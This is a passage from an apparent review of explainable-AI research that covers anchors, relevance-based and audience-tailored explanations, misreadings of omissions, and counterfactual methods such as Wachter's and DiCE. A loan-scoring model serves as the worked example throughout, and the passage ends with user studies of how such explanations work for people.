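Checking every case is easy when a model has four features and a known formula, but impractical for most opaque models. A strict guarantee may also require a very long explanation. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) relaxes the guarantee. An anchor is a rule that matches the case and under which the model almost always gives the same output.

To measure "almost always", the method generates altered versions of the case from a distribution *D*. The precision of a rule *A* is the share of altered cases matching the rule for which the model's output stays the same:

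precision(*A*) = E[1 if *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*), otherwise 0], with *z* drawn from *D*(*z* | *A*)

The method can only estimate this from samples, so it accepts a rule when

P(precision(*A*) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

Ribeiro and colleagues set the threshold τ to 0.95 and δ to 0.05. Among the acceptable rules, they look for the one with the largest coverage, meaning the share of all cases in *D* that match it. The simplest version of the search has four steps:

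1. Start with an empty rule, which matches every case.
2. Create candidates by adding one condition to the rule, using only conditions that are true of the case.
3. Generate altered cases that match the candidates, run the model on them and estimate each candidate's precision. To save time, the algorithm keeps sampling from the current leader and its most promising rival until it is confident that the leader is the best or nearly so.
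4. Stop if the leader's precision is confidently above the threshold. Otherwise, make the leader the new rule and return to step 2.

This version cannot undo a bad early choice, and it ignores coverage. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore keep the ten best candidates at each step and return the acceptable rule with the largest coverage.

Sampling is unnecessary for the loan model. If every combination of values is equally likely, the precisions can be calculated by counting. For example, with income and debt fixed, 31 of the 44 combinations of years and missed payments lead to refusal, so the precision is about 0.70. With income and years fixed, 104 of the 124 combinations of debt and missed payments lead to refusal, so it is about 0.84. The table shows the simple search, where each condition fixes a feature at the applicant's value.

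| Rule so far | Its precision | Adding income | Adding debt | Adding years | Adding missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Income | 0.71 | – | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Income and years | 0.84 | – | 1.00 | – | 0.77 |

With a threshold of 0.95, the search ends with income, years and debt, the minimal sufficient set. With a threshold of 0.80, it would stop at income and years. That explanation is shorter, but 20 of the 124 combinations that match it lead to approval, all of them with low debt. Darwiche and Hirth mention that such an approximation is called "optimistic" because it contains only part of a sufficient reason. The threshold therefore also controls how complex the explanation is, and the method does not determine which value to use.

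Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. The students saw explanations of a few of a model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new cases or answered "I don't know". One model predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For this model, students who had seen one anchor made predictions for 43% of the new cases and got all of them right. After one LIME explanation, they made predictions for 89% and got 68% of those right. LIME therefore led to correct predictions for more of the cases, about 61%, but also to wrong predictions for about 28%.

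Students also took less than half as long per prediction with the anchor. After two explanations for the same model, however, precision was higher with LIME (90%) than with anchors (87%).

The main benefit of anchors seems to be that readers can see whether one applies to a new case by checking if the case matches its rule. LIME's weights don't show which other cases they apply to. Seeing where an explanation applies helps prevent false conclusions, at least among students who know what a model is and are told to answer only when very confident.

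Anchors work worst for borderline cases, where almost any change would alter the output. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a man whom the model gave a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000. His anchor had nine conditions, including his race, occupation and age range, and a reader could learn little from it except that the case was close. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a LIME explanation may be better in such cases. A sufficient explanation can't always be short, and borderline decisions are probably among those people most want to question.

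The Alan Turing Institute adds that the method has to divide continuous features into ranges, which can create arbitrary thresholds. In the loan model, the rule "income at most 30, debt at least 12, at most 2 years in the job" guarantees refusal, but so does the same rule with an income limit of 33. An applicant who reads the first version could easily conclude that an income of 31 would be enough, when they would need 39 with everything else unchanged.

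### Enough for a person's purpose

Neither a sufficient set nor an anchor depends on who is reading it. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, one of the reviews behind the recommendation, approach the matter from the reader's side. They draw on the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued in 1975 that people in a conversation expect each other to follow four maxims:

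- Quantity: give as much information as the other person needs, and no more.
- Quality: say only what you believe and have evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

"Only relevant but sufficient information" nearly restates Grice's maxims of quantity and relation. On Grice's account, omissions matter because listeners assume that a speaker is following the maxims, so they draw conclusions from what the speaker leaves out. Mueller and colleagues note that unnecessary information can mislead too, because someone who hears an explanation of a thing they already understand may start to doubt that they understood it. They conclude that choosing what not to explain is critical.

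On this view, how much information is sufficient depends on the person's goal. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment by Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2016) in which learners' goals determined what counted as a good explanation. Hoffman (2019), in *Conceptual Model and Measurement Issues for Explainable AI*, lists "minimum necessary information" as part of what a system should have on record about its user, alongside the user's knowledge, goals and context. Hoffman, Miller and colleagues stress that goals can also change during use. Someone refused a loan may first want to check that the bank used the right income, and a list of inputs is enough for that. If the inputs are correct, the applicant may then want to know how to get the loan, which requires more than the list.

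This is a better account of the recommendation than the logical one, but it doesn't tell a designer how much information is too little, and existing experiments help less than they could. Mueller and colleagues observe that researchers tend to assume good explanations are complete or correct, and that none of the studies they reviewed included a comparison group given clearly deficient explanations. There is slightly more evidence about giving too much information. In a 2012 experiment by Kulesza and colleagues with a music recommender, participants who learned how the system worked internally showed no sign of being overwhelmed by the extra information.

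### Learning what users find relevant

Miller found that people select a few causes when they explain something. To do this, a speaker needs some idea of what the listener cares about. *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang et al., 2023) introduces a way for a system to learn this. People mark the features they consider relevant in a small sample of cases, and a separate model predicts which features they would consider relevant in new cases. The interface then makes the other features less prominent.

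The researchers tried this with film reviews. A model classified each review as positive or negative, and LIME highlighted the ten words that contributed most. They trained the model on only 200 reviews so that it would make mistakes, and it was right about 85% of the time. Words that people would probably consider irrelevant, such as "this" and "movie", appeared in grey.

In the first experiment, 118 participants judged 20 reviews with the model's help, and the model was wrong about half of them. One group saw the original highlights. A second group had written down relevant words from ten sample reviews, a third had agreed or disagreed with the words that LIME picked, and both saw selective explanations based on their own input. These two groups found the AI more useful than the first group did and reported understanding it better, but also found the task more demanding. Accuracy and overreliance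 did not differ significantly.

Lai and colleagues give two reasons for the lack of improvement. All participants saw the same 20 reviews, and their mistakes clustered in two of them. Participants who had to come up with words also provided only about 11 on average, and their most common choices were all positive. Those who reacted to LIME's words approved about 52. Asking people to criticise an explanation may therefore be a better way to find out what they consider relevant than asking them directly.

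The second experiment, with 161 participants, used the majority opinion of the people who had criticised LIME's words, so participants didn't have to give any input. Selective explanations raised accuracy from 74.6% to 81.8% and reduced overreliance from 44.4% to 31.5% among participants who saw a random selection of reviews, but made no significant difference among those who saw the original 20. The random selection is the better test, though the gains clearly depend on which reviews participants saw. Perceived understanding improved again, while perceived usefulness did not, which suggests that participants in the first experiment had valued giving their own input.

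It is less clear whether participants understood the model better, because Lai and colleagues measured only perceived understanding. When the model was wrong, greying out words raised the share of the remaining highlights that supported the correct answer from 36% to 44%. The words that people considered irrelevant had often misled the model. Selective explanations may therefore have improved decisions by bringing the highlights closer to human judgement, while drawing attention away from how the model reached its output. Greyed-out words remain visible, and Lai and colleagues acknowledge that hiding them completely would make the explanation less faithful.

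This filter could remove the features that an auditor or developer is looking for. If most people think that a postcode has nothing to do with creditworthiness, the interface will play down the postcode even when the model relies on it. For debugging, Lai and colleagues suggest selecting surprising features. For refused loan applicants, they suggest selecting features that the person can change, which in the loan example would put debt ahead of years in the job. They did not test either approach.

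### Tailoring to an audience

A simpler approach is to design explanations for groups of users. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues (2020) distinguish five audiences: domain experts who use the model, people affected by its decisions, developers, managers and regulators. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) describes four groups by their knowledge and goals, with no separate group for managers. The last column of the table applies these four groups to the loan model.

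| Audience | Knowledge | Goal | What might be sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | High technical, low domain | Find faults and improve the model | The formula and the cases it gets wrong |
| Operators, such as loan officers | Low technical, high domain | Make decisions with the model's help | The score of 22, the threshold of 40 and all four contributions |
| Validators, such as auditors | Medium in both | Check fairness and compliance | Every minimal sufficient set for a sample of decisions, to see whether any contains a protected feature |
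| Subjects, such as applicants | Low in both | Understand, contest or come to trust the decision | The values that settled the decision, and a change that would reverse it |

Managers might need only summary figures, such as how often approved applicants repay their loans and whether the bank meets its legal obligations.

The table shows why no single explanation can satisfy the recommendation. The minimal sufficient set would be a reasonable start for the applicant, but a developer already has the formula, and an auditor can't judge fairness from one decision. Audience is only a rough guide to what a person needs. Dhar and colleagues warn that people with different job titles can share a goal, and that one person can have several roles, as when a developer audits a model. They illustrate their framework with an imagined case, so we don't yet know whether users do better with explanations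 designed this way.

At least one of their suggestions looks doubtful. They consider counterfactuals and examples more intuitive than technical explanations for operators and subjects, but laypeople in a study of how readers misinterpret explanations found counterfactuals hard to understand and lacking in detail.

### What readers infer from omissions

That study, by Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. The 200 participants lived in the United Kingdom, and 79% of them had little or no knowledge of machine learning. They saw explanations of a model that used measurements such as glucose and body mass index to predict the risk of a disease. There were four types:

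- A chart of how important each feature is to the model overall.
- A map of how the output for one person changes with two of the features.
- A counterfactual.
- The model itself, which was a decision tree for half of the participants and a formula for the rest.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation contained enough information to judge only one of them true or false. For example, the importance chart showed that the model relied most on glucose, but not whether a higher insulin level would raise the predicted risk. Both models were simple enough to explain exactly, so inaccurate explanations can't have caused participants' mistakes.

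When the explanation contained the answer, 85% of participants judged the statement correctly for the map, 68% for the importance chart, 53% for the counterfactual and 50% for the model itself. They did much worse when the explanation did not contain the answer. Even with the counterfactual, where they did best, only 39% recognised that the answer was missing. Participants who did well when the answer was present were no better than others at recognising when it was missing. With the importance chart and the model itself, participants who drew an unsupported conclusion were more confident than those who correctly answered "cannot infer".

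Xuan and colleagues found that participants recognised gaps less often in the map and the importance chart than in the counterfactual, which was harder for them to understand. Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are also more misleading. The results support a narrower claim, because participants did not recognise gaps significantly less often in the map or the chart than in the model itself, which they understood least.

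Confusion could also produce part of the pattern. Someone who does not understand an explanation may answer "cannot infer" to both statements, and so get the second one right without noticing any gap. Less confident participants chose this answer only slightly more often than average, which is evidence against this possibility but does not rule it out. The finding that people fill gaps is better supported, because it held for all four types of explanation.

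A logically sufficient explanation can lead to this kind of mistake. The refused applicant's sufficient set leaves out missed payments because they could not have changed this decision. The applicant may conclude that the bank doesn't care about missed payments. Suppose the applicant then pays off half the debt, which brings the score to exactly 40, and misses another payment before reapplying. The score falls to 30, and the bank refuses the loan again. The original explanation was correct and minimal, but the applicant also needed to know that missed payments lower the score.

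### Pairing explanations

Xuan and colleagues doubt that it is enough to state what an explanation does not cover, because any explanation omits far too much to list and users may not know how to apply the warnings. They propose adding a second explanation that covers what people are most likely to get wrong. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) develops this into a method. The designer works out what the main explanation conveys and what readers will probably infer wrongly from it, then chooses a second explanation by four criteria. The second explanation should add new information, preferably at a different level of detail. It should also repeat little of the main explanation but share enough context with it for readers to connect the two.

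Three quantities are meant to guide the choice. *H*(*X*) is the amount of intelligible information in an explanation *X*, and *I*(*X*; *Y*) is the information that *X* and *Y* share. The gain from adding *Y* to *X* is

*IG*(*Y*, *X*) = *H*(*Y*) − *I*(*X*; *Y*)

Two explanations shown together should have something in common, even though the second would add the most information if they didn't overlap at all. According to Xuan and colleagues, decision rules and counterfactuals overlap too much to make a good pair, while a counterfactual and a chart of overall feature importance overlap too little, because the counterfactual concerns a single case and the chart concerns the whole model. The earlier study suggested adding feature importance to counterfactuals, and it tested a chart of overall importance. The newer paper recommends a local attribution instead.

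The formula is less exact than it looks, because Xuan and colleagues list factors that could affect *H*, such as the number of features and the format, but don't say how to combine them into a number. For now, designers have to compare pairs by judgement.

Pairing an attribution with a counterfactual suits the loan example. An applicant who sees only the attribution learns that their debt counted in their favour, and may see no reason to reduce it. If they see only the counterfactual, that a debt of 6 would have led to approval, they may conclude that debt was the main problem. The two explanations together show that short time in the job and low income lowered the score the most, and that paying off debt could still make up for them.

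But even this pair does not prevent the mistake about missed payments, because the attribution gives them +5, which a reader could take to mean that they raise the score. A sentence saying that each missed payment lowers the score by 10 would correct this more directly than another explanation. Xuan and colleagues have not yet tested their pairs on users, and they plan to compare them with plain statements of an explanation's limits.

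## How contrastive explanations are constructed

In 1990 the philosopher Peter Lipton proposed a rule for contrastive explanations called the difference condition. To explain why P (the fact) happened rather than Q (the foil), one must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case where Q failed to happen.

Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, applies the rule to two men. Smith has paresis, a disease that untreated syphilis can cause, and Jones does not. If Smith had syphilis and Jones did not, the syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis. If both men had syphilis, it is still a cause of Smith's paresis, but it does not explain the contrast.

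### How the foil narrows the answer

A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, while the government's failure to store food may explain why the famine struck India rather than other countries. There are many ways for a famine not to happen, so asking "why was there a famine?" does little to narrow the search for causes. Comparing India with another country that had a drought holds fixed the drought and every other similarity between the two countries, including those the questioner doesn't know about.

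A contrastive explanation can also be more useful than a full list of causes. Lipton imagines a car that belches black smoke. Many causes of the smoke are also things the engine needs to run, so removing one of them might just stop the car. For a repair, it is more useful to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally.

The difference condition works best when there is only one difference. Suppose the bank approved a second applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 20, 6 years in the job and no missed payments, who scores 80 − 60 + 24 − 0 = 44. The refused applicant scored 22. The second applicant gets 20 more points for income, 16 more for years in the job and 10 more for having no missed payments, but 24 fewer because of debt. The refused applicant would have got the loan with the second applicant's income alone (42 points), or with the second applicant's years in the job and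 payment record together (48 points). The condition does not determine which of these to cite, and Lipton lists cases with several differences among its unsolved problems.

### One case or two

A contrastive question can compare an actual case with an imagined alternative ("Why did this applicant get a refusal rather than a loan?") or with another actual case ("Why did this applicant get a refusal when that one got a loan?"). Miller later formalised both kinds of question with structural models, which represent a situation as variables linked by equations. One can work out what would have happened if a variable had been different by replacing its equation with a fixed value and recalculating the rest.

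*Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (McAreavey and Liu, 2023) defines the one-case version as a pair of values for the same variables, such as "income 30, rather than 39". The first is the actual value, which must be part of a cause of the fact. The second must differ from it and be part of a cause of the foil in some altered version of the situation. The explanation must also be informative, so the person can't already have been certain of the actual value.

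When a question is about two actual cases, both values are on record, so a developer can find the differences by comparing the records. A question about a single case needs an input that may not exist in the data, so someone has to search for it.

Miller's definition sometimes produces strange explanations. In McAreavey and Liu's example, lightning can start a forest fire by itself, and a dropped match can start one if there is spilled benzine. Someone knows that lightning struck, and that there was benzine if anyone dropped a match. By Miller's definition, one explanation of why there was a fire rather than no fire is that nobody dropped a match, while lightning is not an explanation at all.

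McAreavey and Liu trace the problem to an older definition of non-contrastive explanation that Miller had built on. They propose two versions with better foundations. Both allow the lightning as an answer, but they also allow the useless answer that there was a fire because there was a fire. Adding a foil therefore doesn't remove the need for a sound account of causes.

### Searching for a counterfactual

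For a machine-learning model, the usual way to answer the one-case question is to search for a counterfactual, an altered input that would have produced the foil. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, look for the nearest such input by solving

arg min over *x*′, max over λ, of λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

The symbols have these meanings:

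- *x* is the original input, and *x*′ is a candidate counterfactual.
- *f* is the model, which stays unchanged throughout the search.
- *y*′ is the desired output.
- *d*(*x*, *x*′) is the distance between the candidate and the original input.
- λ is a positive number that sets how much a wrong output counts compared with distance.

The first term penalises candidates that miss the desired output, and the second penalises large changes. "Arg min" means that the search returns the candidate with the lowest total. The search has four steps:

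1. Start from a random candidate.
2. Adjust its features to reduce the total, using the same kind of optimiser that trains neural networks.
3. Increase λ and repeat step 2, until the output is close enough to *y*′.
4. Run the search again from other random starting points and keep the best result, since a single run can get stuck on a poor one.

The refused applicant scores 22 and needs 40, so *y*′ is 40. The distance is the sum of the changes in the features, each divided by that feature's range to make them comparable. The ranges are 50 for income, 30 for debt, 10 for years in the job and 3 for missed payments.

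| Change | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income from 30 to 39 | 40 | 0.18 |
| Income to 36 and debt to 10 | 40 | 0.19 |
| Income to 33 and debt to 8 | 40 | 0.19 |
| Debt from 12 to 6 | 40 | 0.20 |
| Years in job from 2 to 7 | 42 | 0.50 |
| Missed payments from 1 to 0 | 32 (still refused) | 0.33 |

The algorithm picks income because it gives the most points per unit of distance. Moving income across its full range changes the score by 2 × 50 = 100 points, compared with 90 for debt. But the distance is calculated from the bank's data and doesn't measure effort, and the applicant may find it much easier to pay off 6,000 of debt than to earn another 9,000 a year.

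The example also shows why λ has to grow. If λ is 0.001, the total is lowest when income rises by only 6.5, which gives a score of 35, because the smaller change offsets the penalty for falling 5 points short. The score is 39.5 if λ is 0.01 and 39.95 if λ is 0.1. The bank would still refuse an applicant with 39.95, so the developer has to round the result up or aim slightly above the threshold.

### How the distance changes the answer

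Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD) instead of its range:

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = sum over features *k* of |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median distance between the values of feature *k* in the data and that feature's median. Dividing by MADₖ makes large changes count for less in features that vary a lot between people, and a few extreme values have little effect on the scale. Adding up absolute changes also tends to produce counterfactuals that alter only a few features, which makes them easier to communicate. This distance measure could reverse the loan result. If the MAD were 8 for income and 6 for debt, the distances would be 9/8 = 1.13 and 6/6 = 1.00, and the algorithm would select the change in debt.

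Wachter and colleagues tested three distances on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average (GPA) and entrance exam score. They asked what changes to these inputs would give each student an average prediction. The table shows two white students, one predicted to do better than average and the other worse.

| Distance | Student with GPA 3.7 and exam score 48.0 | Student with GPA 2.7 and exam score 18.3 |
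|---|---|---|
| Squared changes, unscaled | GPA −1.6, exam 45.9 | GPA 8.4, exam 20.6 |
| Squared changes, scaled by standard deviation | GPA 3.5, exam 33.1 | GPA 2.9, exam 34.1 |
| Absolute changes, scaled by MAD | GPA 3.7, exam 32.4 | GPA 2.7, exam 34.9 |

The unscaled distance produced impossible grades because GPA has a much smaller range than the exam score, so even a huge change in GPA counted as small. The other two distances gave believable values, and only the last left GPA unchanged. All of these answers describe the same network, so the advice depends on which distance the developer picks. McAreavey and Liu note that such choices often have little theoretical or empirical justification, although surveys had already found more than 350 papers on counterfactual explanations.

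### Why an attribution and a counterfactual can seem to disagree

The feature attribution for debt is +9, but one of the counterfactuals involves cutting debt. Both are correct. The attribution is positive because the applicant's debt of 12 is better than the average applicant's 15, while the counterfactual compares the applicant with someone the bank would approve.

Conversely, changing the feature with the largest negative contribution may not change the decision. Here that feature was years in the job, at −12, but increasing them to the average of 5 would raise the score only to 34. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, note that for loans in general, the most important feature may not be enough to change the decision, and the applicant may be unable to change that feature at all.

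### Many counterfactuals that are almost equally near

Four changes in the loan table have distances between 0.18 and 0.20. An algorithm that returns only the nearest omits the other three, one of which might suit the applicant better. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several different counterfactuals. Repeating their search can produce several, but the objective does not ensure that they differ.

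DiCE, the method of Mothilal and colleagues, searches for a whole set at once and rewards variety:

arg min over *c*₁, …, *c*ₖ of (1/*k*) Σ yloss(*f*(*c*ᵢ), *y*) + (λ₁/*k*) Σ dist(*c*ᵢ, *x*) − λ₂ det(**K**)

Here *k* is the number of counterfactuals, *c*ᵢ is one of them, *x* is the original input and *y* is the desired output. The first term, yloss, penalises counterfactuals that don't produce the desired output, and the second penalises distance from the original input. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of distance and variety, respectively. The matrix **K** contains the similarity between each pair of counterfactuals, 1/(1 + dist(*c*ᵢ, *c*ⱼ)), and its determinant, det(**K**), grows as they become less alike. For two counterfactuals with similarity *s*, it is 1 − *s*².

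Mothilal and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.5 and λ₂ to 1. The table applies these weights to three pairs of loan counterfactuals, with distances measured as before. The first term is set to zero because the bank would approve all the counterfactuals. A lower total is better.

| Pair | Average distance from the applicant | Distance from each other | det(**K**) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of 39, or income of 40 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
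| Income of 39, or debt of 6 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.47 | −0.38 |
| Income of 60, or no debt | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | −0.50 |

The diversity term works as intended in the first two rows, where the pairs are equally close to the applicant and the more varied one scores better. But the third pair scores better still, even though it involves far more change than the bank requires. DiCE averages distances over the features instead of adding them, which doesn't change the order of the three pairs.

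DiCE showed the same trade-off in experiments on four datasets about income, loans, credit risk and reoffending. Nearly all of its counterfactuals produced the desired output, and they were more varied than those of simpler methods but further from the original inputs. DiCE reduces this distance afterwards by restoring the original values of numerical features that changed only slightly, as long as the output stays as desired.

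DiCE also uses a different penalty for wrong outputs, which falls to zero once the output is past the threshold by a fixed margin. This avoids some needlessly large changes. A squared penalty with a target of 1 would push a candidate towards a predicted probability of 1, when 0.5 is usually enough.

Later methods changed the search in other ways. CFNOW, as *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) describes it, first finds any input that changes the output and then refines it. *DiCE-Extended* (2025) adds constraints meant to make the counterfactuals more stable, but these constraints lengthen running times for some models.

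More counterfactuals also give users more to read and make it harder to choose among them. Mothilal and colleagues raise the possibility of "choice overload" but did not test for it. They trained a simple classifier on the counterfactuals to stand in for a user who guesses the model's outputs from examples. Its performance improved very quickly with more examples, and they suggest that two might be enough to give a reasonable idea of how the model behaves near the original input. People may need more or fewer than the classifier did. *Using LLMs for Explaining Sets of Counterfactual Examples to Final Users* (2024) uses a language model to explain a set of DiCE's counterfactuals in words. This spares users from comparing rows of values, but someone then has to check that the text matches the values.

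### When the foil is unknown

A search needs a desired output, which the user may not have stated. The foil seems obvious when the only outputs are approval and refusal. If the bank also offered a smaller loan to anyone with 30 points, an applicant who had hoped for that loan would need an income of 34, and telling them to reach 39 would not answer their question. An applicant who wants to know why a neighbour got a loan has a different foil, and the nearest counterfactual may have nothing to do with the neighbour.

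*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) proposes a method for explaining why a software agent with explicit beliefs, goals and preferences took one action instead of another. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. When asked why, it gives six reasons, including that a colleague was out of the office and that it prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. When asked why it did not fetch a colleague's card instead, it gives only two reasons, that it had its own card and that it prefers using that one.

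If the user does not state a foil, Winikoff has the agent find every valid foil and combine the answers. The combined answer is more likely to cover the foil the user had in mind, but it is also longer, because the agent leaves out a reason only if it is irrelevant to every foil. In the bank example, this would mean giving counterfactuals for both loans. Asking the user which foil they meant would keep the answer short but add a step.

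### Changes nobody can make

The nearest counterfactual may require people to become younger or change their race. DiCE lets users limit a feature to a range, choose which features may change, and weight features differently. If the applicant's income is fixed, the search returns the debt of 6. It also does so if the applicant considers income twice as hard to change, because the weighted distance for income is then 0.36.

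Someone has to supply these limits, and the software must support them. *Introducing User Feedback-based Counterfactual Explanations (UFCE)* (2024) presents a method that is built around users' constraints and works with any model that takes tables of data. The paper compares this method with AR, an earlier one that also keeps unchangeable features fixed. It ran AR on logistic regression, a simple type of model.

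Holding a feature constant can also hide discrimination. In one of Mothilal and colleagues' examples, a model predicted that an African-American woman would reoffend, and changing only her race to Caucasian reversed the prediction. She can't act on this, but she or an auditor would want to know it. In the law school experiment, the counterfactuals for Black students always changed their race to white, while those for white students left race unchanged. Wachter and colleagues rightly conclude that a counterfactual that changes race shows that the decision depended on race, but one that doesn't is no evidence that race was irrelevant. A bank could therefore hold race constant when advising applicants and let it vary in audits.

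### Implausible inputs

A counterfactual can also describe a case that could not exist. The law school data recorded race as 0 or 1, but the search returned values such as 0.9 and −0.3. Limiting values to between 0 and 1 would rule out the negatives but still allow fractions. Wachter and colleagues instead ran one search with race fixed at 0 and another with it fixed at 1, then kept the result nearer to the original case. Each yes-or-no feature handled this way doubles the number of searches. DiCE handles categories in a single search by penalizing impossible mixtures and choosing the category with the highest value at the end.

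Checking features one at a time does not rule out implausible combinations, which are an especially serious problem for images. A change too small for people to see can make a classifier label an image completely differently, apparently because the altered image lies just outside the range of real ones. Mathematically, the altered image is a very near counterfactual, but it explains nothing to a person. Wachter and colleagues conclude that researchers need a better way to describe what real images look like before they can rely on counterfactuals for images.

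### Features that cause one another

Both objectives treat features as if each could change alone. But suppose the applicant raises their income to 39 by changing employers. Their years in the job drop to zero, so their score is 78 − 36 + 0 − 10 = 32, and the bank refuses them again. After the move, they would need an income of 43 to be approved.

Mothilal and colleagues measured how often something similar happens in the income data. More than a third of DiCE's counterfactuals that changed a person's education were infeasible, mostly because they added a degree without making the person older. The share was about half for people who already had advanced degrees, because many of their counterfactuals took a degree away. The paper's remedy is to let users state simple causal rules, such as "more education means a higher age", and discard the counterfactuals that break them. This requires someone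 to know the rules, and the search wastes computation on counterfactuals that the filter then removes. Mothilal and colleagues think building the rules into the search would be more efficient, but they left this for later work.

Even with this kind of filter, a counterfactual doesn't show whether following its advice would work. Some counterfactuals for the income data had people marry to earn more, probably because married people in the data had higher incomes. Marrying would change the model's prediction, but not necessarily the person's pay. *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) stresses that methods such as DiCE work from the model trained on the data. They can therefore show what a bank's model would decide about a different application, but not what would happen in the applicant's life.

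Wachter and colleagues defend leaving causes out because an accurate causal model is hard to build and harder to explain to the public, and because people also use counterfactuals to check their data for mistakes. If the bank had recorded an income of 30 for someone who earns 39, correcting the entry would change nothing else, so a counterfactual that ignores causes would be exactly right.

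## What contrastive explanations do for users

Miller's case for contrastive explanations is based on how people explain things to each other. Few researchers have tested whether contrast also helps people who use a model. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations. Only 21% of those papers included any test with users, and about 7% tested the particular properties of the method they proposed.

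Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) reported an early experiment in *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems*. They showed more than 200 people examples of a system's behaviour, with different kinds of explanation or none, and then tested their understanding. According to Warren and colleagues, "why", "why not", "how to" and "what if" explanations all helped people predict and diagnose the system's behaviour, compared with no explanation. But people understood the system better when told why it had done something than when told why it had not done something else.

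The contrastive answer was better than none but worse than a plain reason. An experiment that compares contrastive explanations only with no explanation can't show that the contrast itself helped, because plain reasons might have helped just as much.

### Advice on insulin doses

*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments, each with 45 participants. Participants imagined that they had type 1 diabetes, and a simulated system advised them to take more or less insulin than usual. Each situation listed three factors, such as planned exercise, hours of sleep or the temperature.

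One group saw contrastive rules, for example that the system advises a lower dose because the temperature is below 10 degrees and would have advised a normal dose above 30 degrees. A second group saw two similar past situations, one where the same advice had been correct and one where the alternative had been correct. The third group saw only the advice.

In the first experiment, participants studied 18 situations, then predicted the system's advice in 30 new ones and named the factor that decided it. People who had seen rules were much better at naming the factor than either of the other groups, and they rated their own understanding higher than people without explanations did, but neither kind of explanation significantly improved predictions. Participants' ratings of their understanding were unrelated to how well they predicted the advice (*r* = −0.01).

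With about 15 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement. But van der Waa and colleagues suggest a plausible reason for the result. Each explanation covered a single decision, not the system's overall reasoning. A rule about temperature, for example, doesn't help users predict how the system will respond to exercise.

In the second experiment, the system was right in two thirds of cases, and participants got feedback during practice so that they could learn when it was wrong. Both kinds of explanation made people follow the advice more often, but neither significantly increased the share of correct decisions. The effect on following advice was much clearer for examples than for rules, where it was borderline (*p* = 0.049) and depended on excluding one participant who had followed the advice only a third of the time.

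The researchers had expected examples to persuade people, since they show the system being right in the past, but had expected rules to have little persuasive effect, since they only describe how the system works. If the result for rules holds up, describing the point at which a system's advice changes is enough to make people more willing to accept that advice, even after they have seen the system make mistakes.

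### Predicting a model from counterfactuals

Warren and colleagues compared counterfactuals with plain reasons and with no explanation. Their 127 volunteers tested a fictional app that judges whether a person has drunk too much alcohol to drive. The app used a standard formula with five features: units of alcohol, body weight, duration of drinking, gender, and whether the stomach was full or empty.

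In the training phase, participants guessed the app's answer for each person and then saw the correct one, along with one of three texts:

- Counterfactual: John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 5.
- Causal: John was over the limit because he drank 5 units.
- Description: John was over the limit.

In the test phase, participants predicted the app's answers for new people without feedback or explanations, so the test measured what they had learned.

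Counterfactuals led to more accurate predictions than descriptions did, but not more accurate than causal explanations. Participants were still more satisfied with counterfactuals than with causal explanations, and trusted them more.

It is surprising that accuracy did not differ, because the counterfactuals contained more information. Both explanations of John's result point to the alcohol, but only the counterfactual shows that his limit is between 3 and 5 units. Warren and colleagues had also expected counterfactuals to make people think harder. They cite eye-tracking research in which people looked at several images when they heard a counterfactual, but at only one when they heard a causal statement.

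One possible reason is that the extra information was about John. The number of units that puts someone over the limit depends on the other four features, so John's limit is a poor guide to anyone else's. A counterfactual could still be more useful than a causal explanation to John himself, who might want to know how much he can drink, but the experiment did not test this.

Participants also understood explanations better when they involved categories, such as a full or empty stomach, than when they involved numbers, such as body weight. Most counterfactual algorithms, including DiCE, don't distinguish between the two. Warren and colleagues suggest that "change your credit score from bad to good" may be easier to understand than "increase it from 3.4 to 4.6". But an applicant told only that their debt must go from "high" to "low" doesn't know how much to pay off.

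The choice of counterfactual can matter too. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, had novices learn to feed imaginary aliens in a game. Players shown the nearest counterfactuals benefited more than players shown ones that an algorithm had made more typical of the data, though both groups reported similar experiences. A counterfactual that is more realistic by a mathematical measure may therefore not teach people more.

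Counterfactual reasoning is also difficult. In Lage and colleagues' alien experiment, participants were slower and less accurate when judging whether a change would alter a recommendation than when predicting a recommendation. A counterfactual explanation spares users some of this reasoning by telling them the effect of one change, but they still have to work out the effects of any others themselves.

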